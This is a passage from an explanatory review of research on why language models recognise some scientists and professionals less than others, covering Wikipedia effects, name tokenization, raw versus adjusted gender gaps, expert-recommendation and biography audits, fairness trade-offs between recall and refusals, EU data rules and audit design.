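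A scientist who has published under two surnames, or whose name has several romanised spellings, may therefore be harder for a model to recall than one with the same amount of text under a single name. In places where more women than men change their surnames at marriage, this could contribute to a gender gap, but Nishida and colleagues did not compare women with men.

Even when a model has stored a fact, its developer's choices affect whether it answers. Li found that when GPT-4.1 failed to give the right answer to the hardest questions, it gave a wrong one 98 to 99% of the time. Claude models did so 11% of the time on average and otherwise refused. If a model refuses whenever a name is only weakly familiar, a modest difference in exposure could become a larger difference in answers.

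### How much does a Wikipedia page matter?

After adjusting for citations, publications and career stage, Liu and colleagues found that physicists with a Wikipedia page were more likely to be known to each of the three models they tested, by 9.7 percentage points for Claude, 10.9 for Gemini and 7.2 for GPT-4o. The pages may not have caused the difference, because journalists and universities often write about the same people.

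The researchers therefore looked for a natural experiment, where events split people into groups much as an experimenter would. They give the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends, as October 2023 for Claude 3 and April 2024 for Claude 3.5. They found 53 physicists whose Wikipedia pages first appeared between those dates and compared them with similar physicists.

To make the comparison fair, they used inverse probability weighting. A statistical model estimates each physicist's probability p of getting a page from characteristics such as citations. Each physicist without a new page then counts with a weight of p/(1 − p). Someone with a 50% chance of getting a page has a weight of 1, and someone with a 10% chance has a weight of only 0.11, so the comparison group comes to resemble the 53. With Y equal to 1 for a physicist whom Claude recognises and 0 otherwise, the standard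 formula is:

effect = (1/53) × [sum of Y for the 53 − sum of Y × p/(1 − p) for the others]

The version printed in the paper sums both terms over the 53 physicists with new pages, which would leave out the comparison group. This is presumably a misprint.

The estimated effect is 27 percentage points, with a likely range of 17 to 37. This means Claude recognised about 14 more of the 53 than it would have if they had resembled their peers.

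Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence, but a Wikipedia page may be a result of rising fame. If a physicist wins a major prize in December, newspapers report it, the university publishes a profile and an editor creates a Wikipedia page. All of this text could enter the training data together. A peer with the same citations but no prize would have none of it, and the weighting would not correct for this difference unless it took the prize into account.

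The 53 may also have been better known before their pages existed. Suppose Claude 3.5 recognised 45% of them and 18% of their peers, a difference of 27 points. If Claude 3 had already recognised 20% of the 53 and 8% of the peers, 12 of those points would have existed earlier, leaving only 15 for the page and anything else that happened in those months. The paper does not give Claude 3's results for the same people, so readers can't make this calculation.

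Claude changed between the two versions, so a before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of the pages from the effect of a more capable model. Comparing with peers solves this only if the newer model improved equally for both groups, and it might have improved more for people whom the older model could almost recognise.

#### A tenth of the variance

Wikipedia seems to play a smaller role in Li and Shi's data. Among less prominent researchers, having a Wikipedia page explained about 10% of the variance in NameRank scores across these researchers, while the h-index explained 22%.

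The two results are compatible. Only about 8% of these researchers have a page, so having one can't explain why the other 92% differ among themselves. For a yes-or-no characteristic shared by a fraction q of people, the proportion of variance explained is:

R² = q × (1 − q) × (difference in average score)² / variance

Based on the p-value in Li and Shi's gender comparison, these researchers' scores seem to have a standard deviation of about 0.26 (a variance of 0.068). With q at 0.08 and R² at 0.10, the average recognition scores of researchers with and without a page would differ by about 0.30, or 30 points, even though having a page would explain only a tenth of the variance. Like the 9.7 points for Claude, this difference is an association and may not be caused by the page.

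Even if the 27-point estimate is correct, Wikipedia pages would explain little of the gaps between groups, because few physicists have one. After adjustment, physicists in North America are only about one percentage point more likely than those in Asia to have a page. At 27 points per page, that difference would account for about 0.3 points of Claude's 2.5-point regional gap. Having a page would explain none of the adjusted gender gap, since women and men with similar careers were about equally likely to have one. Longer or more detailed pages for some groups could still contribute to the gaps.

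#### What the test of training cutoffs adds

Li and Shi also used training cutoffs, but to test whether some names score near zero only because they are too recent. They chose people listed as authors on the DeepSeek-V3 report, published in December 2024, and on the documentation for GPT-5, published in August 2025. They compared models with training cutoffs before and after each date.

Recognition of the DeepSeek authors rose by 0.11, from 0.01 in the earlier models to 0.12 in the later ones. That was 0.24 less than the rise for established groups, such as computer science professors, whose recognition rose by 0.35 between the same sets of models because the later ones were generally more capable. For the GPT-5 authors, the corresponding shortfall was 0.17. Li and Shi conclude that appearing in the training text is far from sufficient for recognition.

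A better model can raise recognition by more points for professors, whom models already recognise fairly often, than for people whom models almost never recognise, so the negative numbers don't mean that publication made the authors less known. The results suggest that being one of many listed authors does little to make a person known to models. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, since a Wikipedia page is about one person and usually states several facts about them.

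### Named works and credentials

Li and Shi argue that models recognise people mainly through works with distinctive names, such as a software tool or a method, and much less through medals and titles. They tested groups with different achievements:

| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 0.98 |
| Originators of named methods | 0.65 |
| Authors of award-winning papers | 0.53 |
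| Authors of foundational papers | 0.45 |
| Researchers with 500 to 30,000 citations | 0.40 to 0.46, depending on the sample |
| Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Authors of the GPT-5 documentation | 0.09 |

Works are often better known than their makers. The work scored higher in 7 of the 10 pairs that Li and Shi could compare. For example, the software library Tianshou scores 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scores 0.22. One reason may be that text about a tool often leaves out the person who made it. Every answer about Harrison Chase mentioned LangChain, which he created, but only 22% of answers about LangChain mentioned Chase.

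Li's earlier benchmark supports this. According to the paper, models recognised any researcher behind a tool at least 86% of the time if the tool had its own Wikipedia page or 10,000 or more stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They recognised other researchers with similar citations 34% of the time on average. The paper's own examples include an exception, a researcher connected with the file-sharing system IPFS whom models recognised 69% of the time.

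Winning a medal seems to add little by itself to what models know about a person. Li and Shi tested how well models knew everyone who won a medal at China's 2009 informatics olympiad. The ten lowest-scoring gold medallists averaged 0.078 and the ten highest-scoring silver medallists 0.053, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The medallists that models recognised best had gone on to prominent careers; one is now a professor at Stanford.

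Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Researchers who wrote foundational papers did no better than ordinary researchers, even though their papers are named works. Those who wrote award-winning papers lead by 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.09. The scoring may also favour people with named works, because the name of a tool is specific enough to pass the test. Li and Shi told the judge to be stricter about contest medallists than about most other people, so the marking may account for some of the medallists' low scores.

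Named works could contribute to a gender gap if women's works carried their makers' names less often than men's, or if fewer women had created well-known tools. Li and Shi don't report either figure. The pattern offers one explanation for the two fictional chemists. If manufacturers sell Helsby's coating as the "Helsby coating" and Tolvani's under a company's brand, only text about Helsby's coating will keep repeating its inventor's name.

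### How models split names into tokens

A model reads text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Emily* may be one token, while *Emilee* may be two, "Emi" and "lee". In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (September 2026), Nayeem and Rafiei examined how 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text for language models, treat first names from Florida's voter records.

Among 7,469 common names with a clear gender association, 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. After adjustment for length, frequency and racial association, the odds of being a single token were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's.

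Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary from strings that appear often in text. If writers mention men more often than women, more men's names will be single tokens than the number of men with those names would predict. The difference in tokens may therefore be a sign that the corpus mentions men more often, not a separate cause of unequal knowledge.

Nayeem and Rafiei also tested whether models internally process single-token names differently. They paired 200 of these names with similar names that take two or three tokens, and placed them in prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending. In the middle layers, words that fit the task, such as "excellent" for a fellowship, were on average slightly more probable after the single-token names. The difference varied between models, and for hiring and medical assessment it reversed by the final layer. The researchers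 don't claim that the number of tokens caused the difference, because they could not observe how often each name appeared in training.

The study covers associations with first names, so it doesn't show that models know less about real people whose names take several tokens. Its results also fit poorly with models' low recognition of researchers with common East Asian names, since names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander voters had 1.55 times the odds of being a single token compared with names associated with White voters.

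### Raw and adjusted gaps

Adjusting for citations changes the question a study answers. A raw gap shows whether a model knows as many of the women in a group as of the men. An adjusted gap shows whether it is equally likely to know a woman and a man who have been cited equally often. The following invented example has 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 30 of 60 (50%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |
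| Less cited | 4 of 40 (10%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 100 (34%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |

The raw gap in recognition between men and women is 13 percentage points. The adjusted gap, which is the gap within each citation group, is 5 points. The other 8 points arise because the share of people who are highly cited is 20 points lower among women, and being highly cited raises recognition by 40 points (0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08).

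The case for reporting the raw gap is that it describes what people find when they use the model. Somebody who asks about one of these women gets a true answer 21% of the time, whatever the reason. Also, if colleagues cite women less than men for equally good work, that unfairness affects the model's answers, and adjusting for citations removes its effect from the result.

The adjusted gap is worth reporting because it helps locate the problem. If it were zero, unequal citation could explain the whole raw gap. An adjusted gap of 5 points means something else is involved, such as news coverage, Wikipedia or the way the model handles names. Reporting the adjusted gap also helps keep readers from blaming a model for a difference that already exists in the scientific record.

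Liu and colleagues report Claude's gender gap both with and without adjustment. The adjusted figure alone would leave out more than half of the difference users encounter. Most of the fall comes from adjusting for citations and publications, and adding career stage only lowers the gap from 0.9 points to 0.8.

The adjusted figure can also understate unequal treatment. If women need better work to receive the same number of citations, the women in each citation group have, on average, achieved more than the men. A model that recognised the women and men in each group equally often would still recognise women less often than men with equal achievements.

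Each further adjustment excludes another way that gender might affect whether a model recognizes someone. Adjusting for Wikipedia pages and named works might shrink the 5-point gap to 2 points, but women may be less known because they have fewer of both. For countries, adjusting for the amount of English text would remove much of what makes the gap interesting.

### When fame is measured badly

An adjusted gap can remain even if a model treats equally famous people alike, because citations are an imperfect measure of fame. Suppose each additional unit of fame raises recognition by b, and men in a sample have on average d more units than women. Let r be the share of the variation in citations, within each gender, that reflects real differences in fame, and let the rest be random error. Then:

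raw gap = b × d

adjusted gap = b × d × (1 − r)

If b is 10 percentage points, d is 1 and r is 0.6, the raw gap is 10 points and the adjusted gap is 4. Those 4 points come entirely from the poor measure of fame, but a researcher might take them as evidence that the model treats women differently.

By this formula, an r of about 0.6 would be enough to produce the adjusted gaps that Liu and colleagues found for Claude and GPT-4o, but Gemini's would require an r of only 0.3. All three results use the same citation data, so the same r should apply to each, yet no single value fits them closely. However, the formula is only a rough guide when recognition is this rare.

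The records can be very noisy. In *Remembering Unequally*, Google Scholar listed an average of 15 co-authors per scholar and OpenAlex listed 172, and the lists had little in common. Even accurate citation counts can be a poor guide to how much people write about someone outside academic papers. In Li's benchmark, researchers in information retrieval and in human-computer interaction both averaged about 10,000 citations, but models recognised 57% of the first group and 26% of the second. Each group had only seven people. If the pattern is real and women are more common in the less recognised field, adjusting for citations alone would make a difference between fields look like a gender gap.

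Errors that affect some groups more than others can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. For example, databases sometimes credit people with their namesakes' papers. This mistake can exaggerate a gap between countries because it mostly affects people with common names.

A more direct approach would be to count the training documents that connect each person with their work, then compare women and men with similar counts. Liu and colleagues propose doing this with models such as OLMo 2, whose training text is public. Researchers could also add or remove documents about particular people and retrain the model, as Kandpal and colleagues did with trivia. If a gap remained between women and men with equally informative text about them, that would be much stronger evidence that the model itself contributes to it.

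## What unequal knowledge means for fairness in deployed systems

If a chatbot has information about the battery chemist Martin Helsby but not about Andrea Tolvani, another battery chemist, a conference organiser who asks it for five to invite may leave Tolvani out. A journalist who asks it for a paragraph about Tolvani may print something false, and a company that uses it to rank job applications may reject him. Researchers have measured omissions and false statements in models' answers, but the evidence that unequal knowledge makes people lose jobs or invitations is mostly indirect.

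### Recommending experts

Three audits titled *Whose Name Comes Up?* examine whom models name when a user asks for experts. In the first, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open-weight models for physicists. They asked for the five or the 100 most influential in some requests, and in others specified a subfield, a decade, a career stage or a scholar the experts should resemble. They repeated each request three times a day for a month and checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records.

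Scholars based in the United States made up 30% of the society's authors but more than half of the recommendations in every task. Asian names were the largest group among the authors, but they made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the authors, while White names made up a larger share. The researchers inferred these categories from names, so the categories describe how a reader might perceive a person.

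The gender results are harder to interpret. Four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five. But in a field of 80 men and 20 women, about 32% of five-person lists drawn at random would contain no women. The models also ran at temperature 0, so repeating the requests for a month adds less evidence than it seems to.

A knowledge gap makes all-male lists more common. Suppose everyone in that field is equally qualified, and the model knows half of the men and 40% of the women. It chooses from 40 men and 8 women. The chance of an all-male list rises from 32% to 38%, and women lose a sixth of the places they would otherwise get. Real lists can be more lopsided, because models disproportionately recommend the most prominent of the people they know. The model Gemma 2 9B included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations.

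Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in the second *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the audit to 22 models. They compared each list with the whole field using a parity score:

parity = 1 − ½ × the sum over all groups of |share in the list − share in the field|

If 20% of a field are women and the rest are men, a list of ten with one woman scores 0.90 and a list with no women scores 0.80. A list can therefore score high without including any women. The models' average gender scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, which is probably too low for missing women to be the only cause. Some lists may have contained mostly women, since some requests asked for people similar to a given woman. Names that the labelling tool couldn't classify may also have lowered the scores.

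Espín-Noboa and Méndez found a clearer sign of unequal knowledge when they asked language models for 100 physicists of one gender. The share of names that matched real physicists stayed high for men but was lower for women. This may be partly because physics has fewer women, so a list of 100 women has to include less prominent people.

The third *Whose Name Comes Up?* audit (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scholars a model recommends depend on who is asking, using 928,800 queries to 43 models across six disciplines. The prompts told the model that it was, for example, a PhD student in Ecuador looking for an adviser. Changing the country from Germany to Ecuador lowered the share of recommended scholars who worked in the named country by about 30 percentage points, while changing it from Germany to Japan raised the share by about 18. The prompt didn't ask for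 local scholars, so recommending someone abroad is not an error, but a student in Ecuador would find fewer advisers nearby. Writing the prompt in Spanish or German instead of English made little difference.

These audits show that models leave some groups out of their lists more often than others. The audits did not track whom users then invited or hired, so the loss of real opportunities remains an inference.

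### Writing a biography

For *Gender biases in GPT-4 short biographies*, De Cesare (2026) asked GPT-4 in January 2024 to write three biographies of each of 140 eminent Italian and French people, half of them women. All 140 had a Wikipedia article in the relevant language. GPT-4 produced all 210 biographies requested for men, but 99 of 105 for French women and 93 of 105 for Italian women.

All 18 failures concerned the same six women. If failures were equally likely for women and men, all six people affected would be women only about 1.4% of the time. The gap could still reflect fame, because the Wikipedia articles mentioned the men by name almost three times as often as the women, which suggests that the men's articles were longer. The biographies that GPT-4 did write were similar in average length for women and men. De Cesare's success rate counts the texts that GPT-4 produced, whether or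 not their statements were true.

Even when a model seems to know about someone, it can harm them by answering falsely. GPT-4 refused more often when asked about male founders but gave more wrong names for women's companies, crediting some women's work to other people. A single answer can also combine a refusal with an invention. One response in *Remembering Unequally* advised the user to look up a scholar's co-authors in academic databases, then listed five names as an example answer. A hurried reader could copy those names into a background summary.

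These studies show unequal omissions and errors in the text. They did not measure how people were affected when someone published or relied on a false answer.

### Screening candidates

A screening tool normally receives a CV, so it doesn't need to know the candidate already, but it may still use what it learned about them in training. In Wang and Song's experiments, a famous name raised the leadership ratings of some job applications by up to 0.28 points out of ten. If a company interviews everyone who scores at least 7.0, and both chemists' applications deserve 6.8, a 0.28-point increase for Helsby alone would get Helsby an interview and leave Tolvani without one. It would make no difference to candidates far from the cut-off. Nobody in those experiments had Helsby's modest level of fame, so this harm is also an inference.

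A model's recognition of a candidate would be a poor reason to prefer them, since Li and Shi found that recognition is only loosely related to the h-index. A model may recognise a candidate more easily just because their software has a memorable name.

A human reviewer may not correct a model's biased recommendation. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wilson and colleagues in which people followed biased AI hiring recommendations up to 90% of the time. That result doesn't show how often unequal knowledge produces such recommendations.

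A model's preferences can also differ from its knowledge. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Karim and Tan, 2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the Global South, mainly when that person's country was poorer. Two small open models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the person from the Global North. In a pilot with one request at a time, every model approved every request, so the preferences appeared only when the model had to turn someone down.

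A deployer can't use what a model knows about people to predict whom it will select. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, gave models pairs of candidates who differed in gender and in factors relevant to the decision. Experiments like this measure how a model treats candidates when the prompt supplies the facts. Measuring what the model already knows about them requires a separate test.

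### When fairness criteria conflict

A deployer might want the model to have equal recall for women and men, to hallucinate equally often about them, or to refuse equally often. These three rates add up to 100% in each group, so if each gap is the men's rate minus the women's:

recall gap + hallucination gap + refusal gap = 0

If a model has lower recall for women than for men, it can't have the same hallucination rate and the same refusal rate for both, because it must refuse more questions about women or give more false answers about them.

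Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious, so that it answers only when its internal confidence is high. The model has learned less about the women in this example, so more of its correct answers about them fall below the new threshold. The table shows the results for one question about each of 100 men and 100 women:

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
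| Correct answers | 60 | 50 | 57 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 30 | 8 | 8 |
| Refusals | 20 | 20 | 35 | 52 |

False answers about women fall from 30 to 8, and the hallucination gap disappears. But the recall gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points, and the refusal gap grows from zero to 17 points.

Which version is fairer depends on the use. For biographies, the cautious model is probably better, because a reader who gets a refusal can look elsewhere. For a list of speakers, the same caution leaves out ten women the model could previously name correctly, and the organiser never sees that they are missing.

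The developer could restore equal recall by making the cautious model refuse questions about 17 more men that it could answer correctly. That would satisfy the criterion without helping any woman. An equality target therefore also needs a minimum level of recall.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model fair in every context because there are too many combinations of people and uses. The example supports a more modest conclusion, that a developer can choose a suitable threshold for one use, but the same threshold may increase a different harm in another.

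### Should a model know everyone equally?

Some people would prefer that a model had no information about them. A refusal may protect Tolvani from a stranger who wants to know where he lives or who his relatives are. Adding more text about women to the training data could improve a model's recall of facts about them, but it could also expose more of their private lives to anyone who asks.

The privacy argument is strong for private facts and much weaker for work that people published for others to find. A researcher can respect privacy by testing a model on Tolvani's battery coating and not on his birthplace. Privacy also doesn't justify a disparity that nobody chose. If models have less information about women than about men, that isn't evidence that women asked for more privacy. And an invented biography offers little protection, since strangers may believe it.

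Another view is that a model should reflect the written record, even when the record is unequal. Most Nobel laureates in physics are men, and a model that named equal numbers of women and men as winners would be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* gives another example, in which Claude falsely stated that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that tests which penalise every difference between groups define bias too broadly.

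Kraft and Soulier object that the record depends on who writes it and whom others believe. They use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "epistemic injustice", a wrong done to people as knowers. On this view, a model that faithfully copies an unequal record makes past exclusion look like neutral fact.

The two sides disagree more about totals than about individuals. Reporting the true share of women among laureates is accurate. If a model fails to name a particular woman's published discovery, or Tolvani's coating, its coverage of the record has a gap. Someone who wants models to reflect the record has reason to want both facts included. The harder cases are people whose work nobody has written about, because a model can't learn what no source contains.

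### Does web search close the gap?

Search could give a model facts that it never learned in training, but there is little evidence on whether this helps neglected groups. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. With search, about the same number of recommended names matched real physicists, or slightly more. But the people recommended were less diverse in perceived gender and ethnicity, and parity scores stayed the same or fell, depending on the task.

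Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that search favors people who are easy to find online, who tend to be senior or based in richer countries. Asking for a diverse list improved parity and diversity, but the improvement was smaller when search was on. These results cover one discipline and two models from one company.

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested four newer systems with search, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, on 24 July 2026. The 120 prompts asked for estate agents, car sales staff and insurance brokers in Poland, Ireland, the Netherlands and the Baltic states. The systems named an individual in about 26% of 2,400 answers. On nine matched questions, they named someone 37% of the time in English and 16% in Lithuanian or Estonian, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

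Żatuchin reports no result for gender because the systems named only 26 of the 939 professionals the study had listed in advance. With so few people, the study could reliably detect only a gap of about 25 percentage points or more. Żatuchin works for a company that sells measurements of how visible people and brands are in AI answers, but published the data needed to check most of the results.

Neither study compared a model's answers about the same women and men with search off and on. Deployers can run this comparison themselves to see whether search closes a recall gap.

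### Why monitoring needs labels, and what the law allows

To monitor a gap, a deployer has to know which group each person belongs to. Guessing gender from names is easy but often wrong, particularly for Chinese women, and adding the person's country may help little. In *Who Gets Counted?*, specifying that a set of names was Chinese raised Genderize.io's conditional accuracy by only 3.3 points and reduced its coverage from 79% to 50%.

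The name-based labels in the three scholar audits can help show whether a list looks all-male to a reader, but they are much weaker evidence of whether women are missing from it.

Asking people their gender gives better labels but creates a file of personal information that somebody could leak or misuse. People who told an employer their gender for one purpose may also object to its use in an AI audit. The deployer has to weigh the risk of missing a real disparity against the risk of holding more data about the people that disparity might affect.

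#### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. This principle bears on false biographies, although its application to a model's weights is disputed. It addresses hallucination more directly than omission, because it doesn't require a model to know the same amount about everyone.

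The GDPR gives its strictest protection to special categories of data, which include racial or ethnic origin but not gender or nationality. An auditor needs a legal basis to record gender, and must also qualify for a narrow exception to record ethnic origin. Labels for name origin may fall under the stricter rule if they reveal ethnicity, as may information that someone is trans if it reveals something about the person's health or sex life.

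The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. High-risk systems include many recruitment tools. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The exception did not cover companies that only deploy a system, or ordinary chatbots. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and other AI systems, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Anyone planning an audit will need to check which version is in force.

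Żatuchin's study shows how a researcher can limit the personal data they collect, keep and publish. Żatuchin recorded four fields per person and kept the list of names apart from the results, under one custodian. The list will be deleted by 31 July 2028 unless a new assessment justifies keeping it, and anyone who objects is removed. Żatuchin also withheld the models' answers because they contain personal data about people who never agreed to take part. An audit of false biographies needs the same care because its results are false statements about named people.

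### How to run an audit

An auditor can avoid many of the problems in these studies by following a few rules:

- Test the system that people will use. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends evaluating a system under different design decisions, which here would include search settings and refusal instructions.
- Check that search actually ran. Żatuchin had to repeat 600 calls to an OpenAI model because the first interface did not support search for it. Even after the correction, 23% of that model's answers cited no source.
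- Choose the comparison group to fit the task. For a list of senior battery chemists, that group is qualified senior battery chemists, and using all chemists would mix differences in career stage into the result.
- Vary the length of the list and the user's country. In Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' audit, asking for ten names instead of one lowered the share of real scholars from the requested field by about 42 percentage points. *Who Gets Recommended?* told models to return exactly 50 real papers or scholars, an instruction that could encourage a model to fill the list with weaker answers.
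- Report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately for each group. Mark an answer that refuses and then offers invented examples as false.
- Ask a sample of people for their gender and nationality, and report how many people have no label. The self-reports can then support the statistical corrections for label errors.

The auditor also needs enough different people. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5% threshold, an approximate rule is:

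people needed in each group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average recognition rate and d is the gap. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.10, the audit needs about 400 women and 400 men. Repeating questions about the same 50 people doesn't replace them, because repeated answers resemble one another. In Żatuchin's study, each prompt produced 20 answers with a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect, the factor by which repetition reduces the useful sample, was:

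1 + (20 − 1) × 0.258 = 5.9

The 2,400 answers therefore carried about as much information as 407 independent ones.

### How to use the result

A deployer whose system recommends experts can have it first find candidates in a suitable database, then check their identities and show the evidence for each name. Espín-Noboa and Méndez recommend separating these steps so that users can trace errors. The deployer also needs to check the database, because it may omit people too. Simply telling a model to include more women is risky, since it may fill the list with people who don't exist.

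For biographies, the system should give a source for each claim and decline to write when it has none. The deployer should also let people report errors, and should test whether corrections still hold after the next model update. If these rules lead to many more refusals about one group, better sources about that group may reduce the refusals without bringing back false answers.

For screening, the safest course is to remove names where possible and base the decision on the documents. The deployer can then test whether a name changes the decision by putting different names on the same application. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) uses a similar approach. It supplies papers in the prompt and changes only the signals of authority, so any change in the recommendation must come from those signals. A well-known software project on a CV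 may still identify an applicant whose name has been removed, so the test should cover such projects too.

Guessed gender labels should not be used in decisions about individuals. If a company raised the scores of applicants whom a tool labelled "woman", Tolvani might benefit from a mistaken label, while a woman called Wei Zhang might not get the increase.
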